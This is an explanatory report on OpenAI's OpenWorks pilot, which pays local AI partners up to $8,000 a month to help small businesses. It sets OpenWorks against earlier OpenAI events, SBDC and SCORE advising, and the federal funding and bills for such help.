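# OpenWorks, OpenAI's free AI consulting program for small businesses

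## What OpenAI announced and what led up to it

OpenWorks is a U.S. pilot program in which OpenAI pays local AI experts to help small businesses use AI. The businesses pay nothing. OpenAI and one of its employees, Jake Ottiger, announced the program on November 23, 2026, on X and on the company's website. OpenAI calls the experts OpenWorks Partners. A partner may be one person, a small team or a consultancy, and receives a stipend of up to $8,000 a month for working in person with independently owned businesses nearby. Each business also gets three free months of ChatGPT Business, a paid version of ChatGPT.

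On its program page, *OpenWorks*, OpenAI says it aims to build a nationwide network that reaches every community in America. A partner might do fairly ordinary work, such as helping a business find new customers, launch an advertising campaign or build a tool that its staff can keep using on their own. The pilot covers 20 communities, from New York and Los Angeles to Fargo, North Dakota. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Launches OpenWorks, Paying Local AI Experts Up to $8,000 a Month*, describes the program as already running in them, which is probably too strong because OpenAI was still recruiting its first partners at launch.

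### The products

ChatGPT Business is the ChatGPT plan for teams. OpenAI sells it by the seat, so a business pays for each person who uses it.

ChatGPT Work is an agent, meaning that it carries out tasks in the user's own files and applications, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers a question and leaves the user to act on the answer. OpenAI released it in 2026 alongside its GPT-5.6 model, according to ASBN's *ChatGPT launches small business agent with free in-person training*. OpenAI's *Introducing the ChatGPT for small business program* (2026) suggests several uses. An owner could dictate a rambling voice note and have ChatGPT Work turn it into a short message and send it to several channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Another could hand over customer reviews from several locations and ask for a staff training presentation. OpenAI's *ATV Big Air Tour turned 3 days of work into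 3 hours* describes a real company that OpenAI chose for its own marketing. The company, which has a leadership team of two and runs 26 events around the country, used ChatGPT Work to turn photographs of its merchandise into an inventory website in 15 minutes.

Codex writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. People who can't program can use it to make small custom tools, such as a page that takes cake orders or a script that tidies a spreadsheet. In July 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI wants to help your small business grow* reported that 10 million people were using ChatGPT Work and Codex.

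OpenAI's workshops in 2025 typically left a business with a reusable prompt or a customized chatbot. The two products, an agent and a coding tool, make it easier for a visitor to spend a day in a shop and leave behind a routine that runs across the shop's own systems, or a piece of software.

### Who already gave free advice

American small businesses could get free advice long before OpenAI offered any. Advisers at the Small Business Development Centers (SBDCs), a publicly funded network, help owners with matters such as business plans and funding. *ChatGPT Applications for Small Business Success* (Erwin, 2025), written from the center in Fargo, describes many entrepreneurs as overwhelmed by drafting business plans, designing logos and producing social media posts. It suggests that they let ChatGPT write a loose first draft, for instance of a plan for a pet-grooming service. Fargo is now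 one of the OpenWorks communities, and at least one publicly funded adviser there was recommending ChatGPT 16 months before OpenAI proposed to pay anyone in town to do so.

SCORE is a nonprofit whose volunteers mentor small business owners. Its mentors give their time, and the owners pay nothing.

Google saw the use of such a network before OpenAI did. In 2024 its philanthropic arm gave $10 million to America's SBDC, the association that represents the centers, according to the University of North Dakota's *Google announces $10M grant to America’s Small Business Development Centers* (2024). The money was for free "AI Clinics" at universities and community colleges, where business advisers and students would teach local owners.

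### One-day events with OpenAI's own people

Before offering help to small businesses, OpenAI held hands-on events, which it called Jams, for scientists and nonprofits. Early in 2025 it held one for researchers from the US national laboratories. The Nonprofit Jam followed on July 17, 2025, at ten sites from Brooklyn to Salinas, California, with two philanthropic organizations, the Walton Family Foundation and Emerson Collective, as national partners. OpenAI (2025) counted 996 nonprofit leaders from 695 organizations, and 250 volunteers from its own staff and its partners. Participants spent the day using ChatGPT and a book of ready-made prompts, with someone on hand to answer questions, and each tried to build a working prototype for a task at their own organization. When it announced the event, OpenAI (2025) promised every participant 12 months of ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan for individuals.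 That is four times as long as the free period in OpenWorks, which covers a different product.

According to OpenAI's report, participants most often asked afterwards for more hands-on time on their own projects, and one proposed a follow-up. However, a ranked list in the same report puts better structure and guidance first, so it is unclear which request was most common. OpenAI replied that future Jams would offer more mentoring and continuing support from peers. OpenWorks, which involves repeated visits, may have been a later response to these requests, but this is an inference from the order of events.

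The Small Business Jam followed on November 20, 2025, in San Francisco, New York, Houston, Detroit and Miami. OpenAI organized it with DoorDash, the delivery company, SCORE and local business groups. OpenAI's *Helping 1,000 small businesses build with AI* (2025) described an event for more than 1,000 owners, including accountants, restaurateurs, shopkeepers and hairdressers, each of whom was to leave with at least one tool ready for use. More than 1,000 businesses registered, according to FIU Business' *FIU helps power OpenAI Academy’s effort to bring AI skills*. OpenAI's report on the event (2025) put attendance at 530, with 134 OpenAI volunteers helping. Busy owners sometimes register for events and then cannot leave work, which is one argument for sending the help to them.

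Finding enough volunteers for larger Jams would likely be a second difficulty. Both Jams had about one volunteer for every four participants. At that ratio, a Jam for 10,000 owners would need about 2,500 volunteers for a day, and OpenAI could hardly keep supplying that many from its own offices. It had already added one-hour online sessions in December and January for owners who had missed the day. These ran through OpenAI Academy, its free learning platform, which had reached 2.5 million people by the company's count.

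The Small Business Jam also had a political side. OpenAI's Global Affairs department signed the report on it, and in the week of the announcement the company endorsed two bipartisan bills in Congress that would give small businesses clearer guidance and better training resources for AI.

### Larger numbers, thinner contact

On January 28, 2026, OpenAI announced a much bigger program in Europe, the SME AI Accelerator, which would train 20,000 small and medium-sized businesses in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Ireland and the United Kingdom with the travel company Booking.com. OpenAI's *The next chapter for AI in the EU* (2026) explains the reasoning. It describes a "capability overhang", a gap between what AI systems can do and what people do with them, and cites Eurostat figures for 2025 that put AI adoption at 17% among small businesses and 55% among large enterprises. In OpenAI's view,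 the technology is ready but businesses lack the know-how to use it, and OpenWorks rests on much the same premise.

The target of 20,000 was nearly 38 times the attendance of the Small Business Jam, so the format had to change. OpenAI's *SME AI Accelerator* lists one in-person bootcamp in each country between March and June 2026, in Dublin, Warsaw, London, Munich, Milan and Paris, with local business associations among the partners. Even if each bootcamp had drawn as many people as all five American Jam sites together, the six would have reached fewer than 3,200 people, under a sixth of the target, so most participants would have to join online. The virtual workshop in OpenAI Academy's *SME AI Accelerator* lasts one hour. A café owner, for example, might use it to build a planner that drafts social media posts about the daily specials. That is enough time for a first working example, but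 it leaves little time to look at how a particular café keeps its books or takes its orders.

The one-day events continued in the United States through the spring. OpenAI held another Small Business Jam in Bellevue, Washington, according to the Bellevue Chamber of Commerce's *OpenAI hosts Small Business Jam, increases presence in Bellevue community* (2026). It also ran workshops with the California governor's business office. San Diego State University's *OpenAI Community Event* describes one held at the university on the morning of June 25, and OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT for small businesses* describes another in San Jose, which the local SBDC co-hosted.

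By then, many owners were already familiar with ChatGPT. At least four million people in the United States used it in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business, according to OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026). Most were in fields such as consulting, online retail, home services and restaurants. The figure comes from OpenAI's analysis of its own product and includes people who were only planning a business. Still, it suggests that the task had shifted from getting owners to try ChatGPT to getting them to use it for more.

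The ChatGPT for small business program, which OpenAI launched on July 21, 2026, fits that shift. It turned scattered events into a standing offer with four parts:

- webinars on using ChatGPT Work for accounting, marketing, online sales and the like;
- in-person "academies" around the country, led by the OpenAI Academy team;
- guides, some of which an owner can load straight into ChatGPT Work to start a workflow, meaning a repeatable series of steps for a recurring task;
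- add-ons and special offers from companies whose software small businesses often use already, among them Shopify, Intuit, Dropbox and Wix.

TechInformed's *OpenAI adds hands-on AI support for small businesses* reports that participants at a session in Monterey County, California, two days after the launch would learn when to use features such as web search, data analysis and voice mode, then build things like an assistant that answers customers' common questions. The content was similar to that of the previous year's Jams. The larger changes were that the program had no end date and centered on one product, the agent. OpenAI also asked owners to send their feedback directly to its product and sales teams.

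### Other people's advisers, then paid partners

Until then, OpenAI's own staff had led most of the teaching. On September 30, 2026, the company announced a partnership with America's SBDC under which OpenAI Academy trains the centers' advisers, who then run workshops, with a first target of at least 1,000 businesses. (OpenAI's announcement, *Helping small businesses put AI to work*, is dated September 30, and Mchunu (2026) gives the same date in *America's SBDC and OpenAI Bet on Local Advisors*, though Faisal places the partnership in October.) OpenAI argued that owners lack the time to work out where to start with AI, and that a trusted adviser makes the first step easier.

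The partnership expanded a role that SBDC consultants already had. According to FIU Business, they had guided owners alongside OpenAI's mentors at the Miami site of the Small Business Jam. The partnership made them the teachers, which partly solves the problem of the volunteers. A trained adviser can hold a workshop without anyone from OpenAI present, and already knows some of the businesses. But advisers work for the center and also have to spend time on loan applications and business plans, which leaves less for AI.

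OpenWorks came less than eight weeks later, too soon for OpenAI to have learned much from the SBDC workshops. The two programs look more like parallel attempts at the same problem than successive versions of one program. OpenWorks is more intensive. OpenAI pays people specifically for the AI work and expects them to spend several days a month with local businesses, on projects that start from each business's needs. The Jams, bootcamps and webinars all had owners attend a lesson, and the SBDC partnership also starts with a workshop, although its advisers are supposed to follow up.

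OpenAI had already arranged outside help for small businesses before OpenWorks. In November 2025, SearchKings became a "services partner" in an OpenAI licensing program for small businesses, to guide them in using AI, according to TechIntelPro's *SearchKings Partners with OpenAI for SMB ChatGPT Team Program* (2025). OpenWorks adds a monthly stipend and ties the help to a particular place. Most of the pilot locations did not host the Small Business Jam in 2025, and of the five cities that did, only New York and Houston are in the pilot.

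## How OpenWorks operates

OpenAI's program page links to two forms, one for people who want to become partners and one for businesses that want help. According to the page's brief introduction, OpenAI will "fund and equip" the partners, and the business owners will choose the projects. Two news reports of November 24, 2026, one by Faisal and the other by Williams (2026), *Earning 7 thousand euros a month to teach artificial intelligence*, give more detailed terms and agree on most points.

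On December 2, nine days after the launch, the program page still said that OpenAI was recruiting its first partners. The rest of this section therefore mostly describes how the program is meant to work.

### Applying to be a partner

Williams reports that individuals, small teams and consultancies in software and AI can apply without any particular qualification, but the form asks them to describe at least one problem they have solved with AI, and the result. They must also link to a professional profile or portfolio. According to Faisal, the form also asks which businesses the applicant would help first.

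These questions favor practical experience over credentials. A bookkeeper who automated her employer's invoices could answer them about as well as a software engineer. Someone who only writes good prompts might struggle, because a partner has to find the problem in a business and build something the owner and staff can use on their own. But one solved problem is a fairly low requirement, and applicants describe it themselves. Neither report mentions an interview, a practical test or a call to a former client, so it is hard to tell how carefully OpenAI will choose partners.

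An applicant's answer to the question about which businesses to help first gives OpenAI some idea of their local ties. A partner who already knows five shop owners can start work in the first week, while one without local ties might spend a month finding them. But partners may first help their friends or existing clients, who may not need help the most.

OpenWorks is separate from the OpenAI Partner Network, a much larger program for companies that sell and install OpenAI's products. The network had about 2,500 members worldwide after four months, according to *OpenAI Partner Network Hits 2,500 Partners And 300K Badges* (Haranas, 2026). Its members earn badges, rise through three tiers (Select, Advanced and Elite) and can sell jointly with OpenAI. They make money from their customers, whereas OpenAI pays OpenWorks Partners to advise small businesses for free. The reports on OpenWorks don't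 mention any rule against a consultancy belonging to both programs.

### Duties and pay

Faisal reports that partners commit to four full days of free, in-person work with local businesses each month, plus one community workshop. Williams also reports four days and a monthly session, but describes the four days as a minimum. The introduction to OpenAI's program page doesn't give a number, so the figure comes from the two news reports. The difference matters to applicants because a partner who works six days for the same stipend earns a third less per day than one who works four.

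Twelve full stipends would add up to $96,000, but Faisal reports that OpenAI does not promise partners that sum or present the role as full-time work. It is unclear whether every partner will get the full $8,000 a month, or whether a team of three would share one stipend or receive more. Partners also get tools, resources and help with their workshops.

A partner who receives the full stipend and works four days a month earns $2,000 a day. If the workshop takes a fifth day, the rate falls to $1,600. Neither figure counts preparation. A partner who spends a day at home building and testing for every day on site, plus a day on the workshop, works nine days and earns about $890 a day. That is still good pay in most of the country, but it is less than half the $2,000 rate. Travel between businesses would lower it further.

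Five days is less than a quarter of the working days in a month, so a consultancy or freelancer could take part and keep their paying clients. The choice is harder for someone with an ordinary job, who would need either an employer willing to give up those days or enough confidence in the stipend to resign. Resigning is risky because OpenAI has not said how long the stipends will last.

### Which businesses qualify

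According to Faisal, OpenAI's examples of eligible independent businesses are restaurants, retailers, service firms and manufacturers, and the owners need no technical experience. The program excludes businesses with venture capital backing or a private equity owner, as well as software companies, including those that sell software by subscription.

These rules look fairly broad, although Faisal calls them deliberately narrow. Few restaurants, hairdressers or machine shops have ever taken venture capital, so the rules exclude only a small share of the businesses on a typical main street. They do exclude companies that could probably manage without free help because they employ programmers or have investors who can pay for advice. The private equity rule may matter most in trades such as dentistry, veterinary care and plumbing, where investment firms have bought many local businesses and often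 kept the old names. As a result, two veterinary clinics could look alike to customers even though only one qualifies.

The reports give no upper limit on staff or revenue, so it is unclear how large a business can be and still qualify. They also don't cover how OpenAI treats franchises, such as a sandwich shop owned by a local family that follows a national chain's rules and uses its software. Farms appear to qualify, since one of OpenAI's launch examples is a vegetable grower.

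### The 20 communities

Faisal lists all the pilot locations. By region, they are:

- Northeast: New York
- Midwest: Chicago, Cleveland, Fargo, Kansas City, Madison, South Bend and St. Louis
- South: Atlanta, Austin, Charleston, Charlotte, Houston, Nashville and Oklahoma City
- West: Incline Village, Los Angeles, Olympia and Seattle
- Jackson, which could be the capital of Mississippi or one of several smaller towns, as the list does not give states

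The Northeast has only one location, while Washington State has two that are about an hour's drive apart. The locations include both New York, which has more than eight million people, and Incline Village, a resort community on the Nevada side of Lake Tahoe with fewer than 10,000. Neither report explains how OpenAI chose them.

A listed community may not yet have a partner. A café owner in Cleveland, for example, can fill in the form for businesses, but someone nearby has to apply, pass OpenAI's selection and start work before anyone can visit the café. OpenAI also invites people outside the 20 communities to apply to bring the program to their hometowns, and says that more communities will follow. The list seems to show where OpenAI wants to begin, and a strong applicant in Boise might start work before a listed city with weak applicants has a partner.

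### From sign-up to finished project

Once a business has a partner, it gets one-on-one guidance, practice with tools it already uses, and the three free months of ChatGPT Business. The owner decides what to work on. This should keep partners from arriving with a standard demonstration, although an owner who has barely used AI may not know what to ask for. In practice, the partner will probably suggest a few projects and let the owner pick one.

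The reports don't describe a fixed sequence of visits, but the work could go like this at a hypothetical plumbing company where requests for quotes sit unanswered for days. On the first visit, the partner watches the office manager handle several requests, collects the price list and some old quotes, and sets up a workflow in which ChatGPT Work reads each new request and drafts a quote for the manager to check. The staff use it for two weeks and note its mistakes, such as leaving out the charge for weekend work or misreading the size of a boiler. On the second visit, the partner corrects these mistakes and has the manager change a price in the workflow without help, since prices will change after the partner leaves.

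That last exercise tests whether the staff can run the tool alone, which is a harder goal than building a prototype at a Jam. Unlike a prototype, which has to work only once in front of the person who built it, a tool in daily use has to handle unusual requests, new staff and changes in the software it depends on.

The free three-month subscription may be too short for businesses to judge some projects. If it starts on the day of the first visit and the two visits are a month apart, a business has about two months to use the finished workflow before deciding whether to pay. In one of OpenAI's launch examples, the vegetable grower counted new customers over four months. Neither report specifies when the three months begin or whether partners will return to a business after finishing a project.

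It is also unclear who will repair a tool that breaks later. According to Nebula's *OpenAI filed the trademark “OPENWORKS”*, OpenAI's trademark application for the OpenWorks name, filed on launch day, covers maintaining AI software and connecting AI models to an organization's data and applications, as well as business advice and charitable programs. This is weak evidence that OpenAI plans to offer repairs, since companies tend to draft such applications broadly.

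### How many businesses the pilot could reach

OpenAI has not said how many partners it plans to recruit. To get a rough idea of the scale, suppose that each of the 20 communities has one partner, who works four days a month with businesses and receives the full stipend. The pilot would then supply 80 business-days a month (a business-day being one partner's full day with one business) and cost at most $160,000 a month in stipends. The number of businesses it reaches depends on how long each project takes:

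| Days per business | Businesses per month | Businesses per year | Maximum stipend cost per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 960 | $2,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 480 | $4,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 240 | $8,000 |

These figures are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI. They assume that partners never lose a day to a cancelled visit and that each business gets help only once. The costs include partners' time on workshops and preparation, which the stipend also pays for, but leave out the free subscriptions and OpenAI's staff.

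Two days per business seems a reasonable middle case. At that rate, 20 partners would help 480 businesses in a year, slightly fewer than the 530 people who came to the Small Business Jam in a single day, though each business would get far more attention. To help 1,000 businesses in a year, OpenAI's first target for its workshops with America's SBDC, OpenWorks would need about 42 partners and up to $4 million in stipends.

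Twenty full stipends cost OpenAI $1.92 million a year, little more than 1% of the $150 million in funding that Haranas reports for the OpenAI Partner Network, so money is unlikely to limit the pilot. Finding good partners may be harder than funding them, because each new community needs someone who can build things with AI, explain them to a busy owner and spare five days a month.

The monthly workshops could reach many more people than the visits. Twenty partners would hold 240 workshops a year, and if 20 people came to each, total attendance would be 4,800, ten times the number of businesses that get two days of individual help. A workshop gives an owner roughly what the Jams already offered, so any figure OpenAI later publishes for businesses "reached" or "supported" will be hard to interpret unless it counts workshops and visits separately.

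One partner per community would also spread the help very unevenly. At 24 businesses a year, a partner could help a good share of the shops and restaurants in Incline Village within a few years but would make no visible difference in New York. OpenAI will probably need several partners in the large cities, which would raise both the capacity and the cost above the figures in the table.

### Terms that OpenAI has not published

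In its public description of the program, OpenAI does not specify the number of partners, the length of the funding, how it sets each stipend, or several other practical matters. It may settle some of these in its agreements with individual partners.

OpenAI has not said whether partners will be employees or independent contractors, though the word "stipend" and the part-time hours suggest contractors. In the United States, contractors generally pay both the worker's and the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, about 15% of most of their net earnings, and arrange their own health insurance. If partners are contractors, a full stipend would be worth noticeably less than the same amount in wages.

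Ownership of the finished tools is also unsettled. Under American copyright law, a contractor who writes a program usually owns it unless a written agreement transfers the rights. If Codex wrote most of the code, little of it may be protected, because copyright covers only what a human author contributed. Control of the accounts probably matters more to a small shop than copyright. If the inventory tool runs under the partner's login, the shop could lose it when the partner leaves the program, even if the shop owns the copyright.

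If the plumbing company's workflow leaves a zero off a price and the customer accepts the quote, the company would probably have to deal with the customer first, and might then try to recover the loss from the partner or OpenAI. A consultancy may already have insurance for such mistakes, but an individual who applied on the strength of one good project may not. Partners will also see customer lists, supplier prices and perhaps payroll records. The public description doesn't list the confidentiality rules they must follow, which are separate from how ChatGPT Business handles the data a company puts into it.

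OpenAI has not said whether partners may sell paid work to the businesses they help. A ban would make the advice easier to trust, but it could leave an owner with nobody to do a second project, because the person who best understands the first would have to refuse. If OpenAI allows such sales, consultancies could use the free days to find clients, and a partner might be tempted to leave a tool slightly unfinished to win paid work.

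## How OpenWorks differs from training, mentoring and paid consulting

OpenAI describes OpenWorks as "free, hands-on AI support", Faisal calls it coaching, and much of the work looks like consulting. OpenAI also uses "hands-on" for the webinars in its July program, in which owners watch demonstrations and get prompts to try, so the term doesn't show what kind of help OpenWorks is. It is more useful to compare kinds of help by who pays for them, who chooses the problem, who does the work, and what the business has once the helper leaves.

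### Four kinds of help

Suppose a bakery throws away too much bread every evening. It could get help in several ways.

Training teaches a skill, usually to a group. The organizer chooses the content, such as how to use AI to forecast sales, before the baker arrives. The baker does the exercises and learns a skill that may or may not reduce the waste. The baker, a charity, a company or the government might pay for the class.

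Mentoring is repeated advice, often free, from someone with more experience. The baker brings the problem to a mentor, perhaps a retired grocer, who asks what sells on rainy days and suggests baking in two batches. The baker does all the work, and ends up with a better decision and someone to call about the next one.

In consulting, a client pays an expert to solve a particular problem. For example, a baker and a consultant agree on the problem, and the consultant does most of the work and delivers something specific, such as a spreadsheet that calculates the next day's flour order. Because the baker is paying, she can reject a poor result or hire someone else.

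Product onboarding is help that a seller gives new customers so that they use the product. The seller pays for it and expects to recover the cost from later sales. For example, a company that makes cash registers might send someone to install one in a bakery and explain its sales reports. Because the help focuses on the product, the baker learns to use the register but may not get help with other parts of her business, such as baking.

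Real programs mix these kinds of help. A good consultant also teaches, and an onboarding visit includes some training. The four questions still help because a program can resemble consulting in who does the work and onboarding in who pays.

### Free workshops and advice

OpenAI's partnership with America's SBDC is mainly training. In the first phase, OpenAI Academy plans to train about 150 SBDC advisers through its Community Trainer Program, according to Mchunu. Each participating network then holds at least one workshop, where owners try AI on tasks from their own businesses and write a plan for using it. Advisers and owners who complete a workshop get free access to ChatGPT Plus, the plan for individuals. The two organizations also intend to write playbooks, possibly on subjects such as exporting and government contracting, to spread the training beyond the pilot states.

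The advisers are supposed to follow up with owners after the training, which could make it more like mentoring. The target of 1,000 businesses is about seven per adviser, few enough for an adviser to visit them all. But a single phone call could also count as following up, and the advisers are busy. The network serves about a million entrepreneurs a year, according to OpenAI figures that Mchunu cites. It has nearly 1,000 local centers, so each serves roughly 1,000 people a year on average.

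Google's 2024 grant to the SBDC network paid for a similar program, AI U. The program was to offer free AI services as well as training, according to *America’s SBDCs receive $10 million to connect small businesses with AI training* (2024). The grant included more than 500 scholarships for advisers to take a Google course on AI. Mchunu reports that AI U has since trained more than 500 advisers, and FedScoop mentions that AI U offers one-on-one coaching. America's SBDC also planned an online AI summit session about Elissa Rand, the owner of Cleaned to Perfection in New York, and the advice she got from an adviser trained by AI U.

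AI U is probably the closest precedent for OpenWorks, since in both an AI company funds free, local, one-on-one help. The main difference is that OpenAI picks and pays its OpenWorks Partners directly, while Google gave its money to an association whose members already had advisers on staff. An SBDC adviser can also spend the whole appointment on something other than AI. If the bakery's main problem is an expensive lease, the adviser can help the baker prepare to renegotiate it, whereas a partner would more likely look for a task that AI could do.

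The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a large business association, runs Small Business B(AI)sics, which is much closer to pure training. It announced the program in October 2025 and aimed to reach 40,000 owners over three years (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber and U.S. Chamber Foundation Launch Small Business B(AI)sics Initiative*, 2025). The courses opened on April 29, 2026. They are free, and owners can take them online at their own pace, join live sessions or attend workshops at some local chambers (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). A florist and a machine shop can take the same course, and each has to work out how to apply it to its own business.

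Google's philanthropic arm also supports this program through its AI Opportunity Fund. In 2024 the fund had $75 million and aimed to teach AI skills to more than a million Americans, or at most $75 a person, according to figures from America's SBDC (2024). Two days with an OpenWorks Partner would cost OpenAI up to $4,000 per business, over 50 times as much. The Chamber's goal is also equivalent to about 13,000 owners a year, about 28 times the number of businesses that 20 partners could help at two days each. OpenWorks has to produce much larger gains per business to justify its higher cost and smaller reach. A basic course may be enough for an owner who only wants help writing emails.

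Google also teaches small businesses itself. By October 2024, its Digital Coaches program had trained more than 235,000 of them in subjects such as selling online and connecting with customers, according to America's SBDC. Most of what Google has offered or funded is therefore training, and AI U comes closest to helping individual businesses with their own problems.

### Mentoring by volunteers

At SCORE, a volunteer mentor talks with an owner about whatever problem the owner raises. The mentor might notice that a caterer charges too little for weddings, and the caterer would then rewrite the price list herself. OpenWorks also lets the owner choose the problem, but a partner is supposed to stay and help make the new price list or a tool to keep it up to date.

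The stipend makes that possible. SCORE would struggle to ask a volunteer to spend two full days setting up software in someone else's shop, and many of its mentors may know a lot about running a business but not how to connect an AI agent to a booking system. OpenAI can require both the time and the technical experience because it pays for them. It can't as easily buy the judgment of someone who has run a restaurant for 30 years, and a partner without that background might automate the weekly order for a dish the restaurant should stop serving.

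Volunteer mentoring still costs money, since someone has to recruit the mentors and match them with owners. SCORE relies on the federal Small Business Administration (SBA) for much of this money. The House Small Business Committee Democrats (2026) complained in a January 26 letter that the SBA had withheld $9.7 million that Congress had approved for SCORE for part of 2025.

### Consultants who sell OpenAI's products

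Members of the OpenAI Partner Network do ordinary consulting and installation for paying customers. *OpenAI's Inaugural Partner Network Is Officially Live; What Partners Need To Know* (Haranas, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to train 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026. OpenAI's $150 million for the network funds training, support, marketing, and part of the cost of delivering the work. Members must perform well in both sales and technical work to rise through the tiers.

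OpenAI says the network has room for small companies, but Colleen Kapase, the executive in charge, gave companies of 100 to 150 people as examples, and the larger members include Accenture and Boston Consulting Group. A consultancy of that size needs projects big enough to pay its staff, and a café that needs help organizing its inbox rarely has one. OpenWorks accepts individuals and pays them, whether or not the café could afford to.

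A paying customer can also choose a consultant who works with several AI suppliers. Justin Copie, the chief executive of Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that his company picks the best model for each use, even as it considered joining OpenAI's network. OpenWorks gives the business a free three-month ChatGPT subscription, which makes ChatGPT the obvious place to start, although the program's public description doesn't forbid a partner from recommending another company's tool.

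### Where OpenWorks fits

The table below applies the four questions to OpenWorks and five other programs. The entries describe the usual or intended arrangement, and individual cases will differ.

| Program | Who pays | Who chooses the problem | Who does the work | What the business has afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and America's SBDC | Public funds support the centers; OpenAI trains the advisers and provides ChatGPT Plus | The organizers choose the lesson; owners choose tasks to practice on | The owner, with some follow-up from an adviser | Basic skills, a plan and ChatGPT Plus |
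| SCORE | Federal funds support the organization; mentors volunteer | The owner | The owner | Advice and a continuing contact |
| Small Business B(AI)sics | The Chamber and its foundation, with money from Google | The course designers | The owner | Basic skills |
| OpenAI Partner Network | The customer, with some support from OpenAI | The customer and the consultancy | Mostly the consultancy | A working system |
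| ChatGPT for small business program | OpenAI | Mostly OpenAI | The owner | Familiarity with ChatGPT Work and some ready-made workflows |
| OpenWorks | OpenAI | The owner, probably with suggestions from the partner | The partner and the staff | A tool or workflow that the staff can run, and a trial subscription |

OpenWorks is best described as consulting that a supplier pays for. Like a consultant, the partner comes to one business and works on its problem. The program resembles onboarding because the supplier pays. The program's monthly community workshop, however, is training.

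The ChatGPT for small business program, by contrast, is mostly onboarding. OpenAI presents it as training, but nearly all of it concerns ChatGPT Work. TechRadar made the same point in its headline, writing that OpenAI wanted to help small businesses grow "if you use ChatGPT more". OpenWorks could be more than onboarding if its partners really do begin with the owner's problem. For example, an owner planning an advertising campaign needs to decide on a budget, a target customer and a reason for that customer to buy before using ChatGPT.

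A business that hires a consultant can withhold the last payment until a faulty spreadsheet is fixed. An unhappy owner in OpenWorks can complain or stop taking visits, but has no payment to withhold, and the partner answers to OpenAI. Free visits do help owners who have never used AI, because they can't easily judge what a consultant's day is worth and may turn down useful work for that reason. In OpenWorks, they risk only their time and whatever trouble a badly made tool causes.

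### A partner who builds everything alone

Suppose a hardware store wants to know when to reorder screws. The partner collects the sales records, builds a small inventory tool at home with Codex and sends the owner a link. The owner chose the problem, the partner did all the work, and the store has a finished product that works, so this is almost pure consulting, except that OpenAI pays.

A store that gets an inventory tool without the promised guidance or practice has received only part of what OpenAI describes. A clerk can use the tool without having helped to make it. But if a supplier changed its product codes, a clerk who had sat beside the partner might know where the tool keeps the codes and ask Codex to update them. Without that experience, the clerk would have to call the partner or go back to counting boxes.

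Still, the partner is sometimes right to build alone. An owner who already works 60 hours a week may not want to learn to build software, just as most people who hire an electrician don't want to learn to wire a house. Making her sit through the work would use up time that the program is supposed to save. But she can pay an electrician to come back, while OpenAI has not explained who will maintain the tools. A reasonable compromise is for the partner to build alone and then, as in the plumbing example, have someone at the store make a change without help.

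### A partner who only demonstrates features

If a partner spends a morning showing a florist how to use ChatGPT's voice mode, web search and data analysis, that is onboarding, however friendly and well informed the partner is. OpenAI pays, the session covers the product's features, and the florist leaves with a free trial and more knowledge of ChatGPT.

But suppose the florist had said that she forgets orders because she can't write them down while her hands are wet. The partner then shows her how to dictate the orders to ChatGPT and get a list at the end of the day. The partner may demonstrate the same feature as before and build nothing, but the visit now starts from the florist's own problem. Such a visit is closer to individual training and may be worth more to her than an elaborate tool.

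If the partner could give the same demonstration to the shop next door, the visit is probably onboarding. In the second version, a neighboring shoe repairer with dry hands and few phone orders would need different help.

Demonstrations can also be a sensible first step, as in the Monterey County session that TechInformed described. An owner who doesn't know that ChatGPT can read a spreadsheet is unlikely to ask for help with one. But a partner with several businesses to visit may stop after the demonstration, since it takes an hour and needs no preparation. Counting visits would not reveal this, so OpenAI would learn more by asking each owner a month later what problem the partner worked on and whether the staff still use the result.

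### Federal law and money for AI advice

The SBDCs are the nearest nationwide alternative to OpenWorks, so it matters whether they must offer AI advice and whether they receive funding for it. *Small Business Development Centers and AI in 2026* (2026), a guide by the marketing agency Adventure Media, is wrong on nearly every point when it describes the AI for Main Street Act as a "signed mandate" that came with new federal funding, annual reporting and required outreach to rural, minority-owned and veteran-owned businesses.

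The bill was almost certainly not law when Adventure Media published its guide in April 2026. The House of Representatives passed it on January 20, 2026, by 395 votes to 14, according to Senator Husted (2026). The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Senate's small business committee on January 26. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell had already introduced a Senate version, *S. 3586* (2026), which went to the same committee. In an opening statement on August 5, Young was still describing what the legislation "would" do (*Young Chairs Hearing on Future of American Small Businesses*, 2026).

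The House text of the *AI for Main Street Act* is also more modest than the guide suggests. It would require the centers to give small businesses information, guidance and training on AI, including on how to protect their data, improve cybersecurity and use AI in their operations. The centers would also have to tell businesses about AI "to the extent practical". The text contains no reporting requirement and no list of groups to reach, and it states that it authorizes no additional money. A center that already runs AI workshops might have to change very little, while one that doesn't would have to cut back on other work to make time. The centers would not have to build tools for businesses, so the law would expand training and advice more than the kind of help OpenWorks offers.

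Cantwell and Senator Jerry Moran have proposed another bill, the Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training Act of 2026. It would have the Department of Commerce write AI training materials and distribute them through the SBDCs, SCORE and similar organizations, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Moran Reintroduce Bill to Help Small Business Leverage AI Tools*. The department could also give grants to organizations that use the materials, with at least a quarter of the money going to small businesses in rural or underserved areas. Private donations could help pay for these grants, so AI companies might fund training that the government designed, which would separate the sponsor from the training content more clearly than OpenWorks does.

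AI companies have already supplied much of the new money for AI advice at the SBDCs. The SBA's *ASBDC AI Day Virtual Summit* lists the network's summit as a partner organization's event, with SBDC advisers from three states and a speaker from Google on the program. The government contributes more through the grants that support the centers and their advisers. The SBA awards these grants to outside "resource partners", of which the SBDC program is the most prominent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration's FY2027 Small Business Administration (SBA) Budget Request*.

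Those grants could end despite the bills in Congress. The administration's 2027 budget request would end federal funding for the SBDCs and SCORE, according to the Coleman Report's *SBA’s 2027 Proposed Budget Supports $40 Billion in 7(a)*. It would cut funding for the group of programs they belong to from $330 million to $21.4 million. Congress makes the final decision. Legis1 notes that Congress funded the SBDCs for 2026, when the administration had wanted to keep them and eliminate the other 15 programs in the group.

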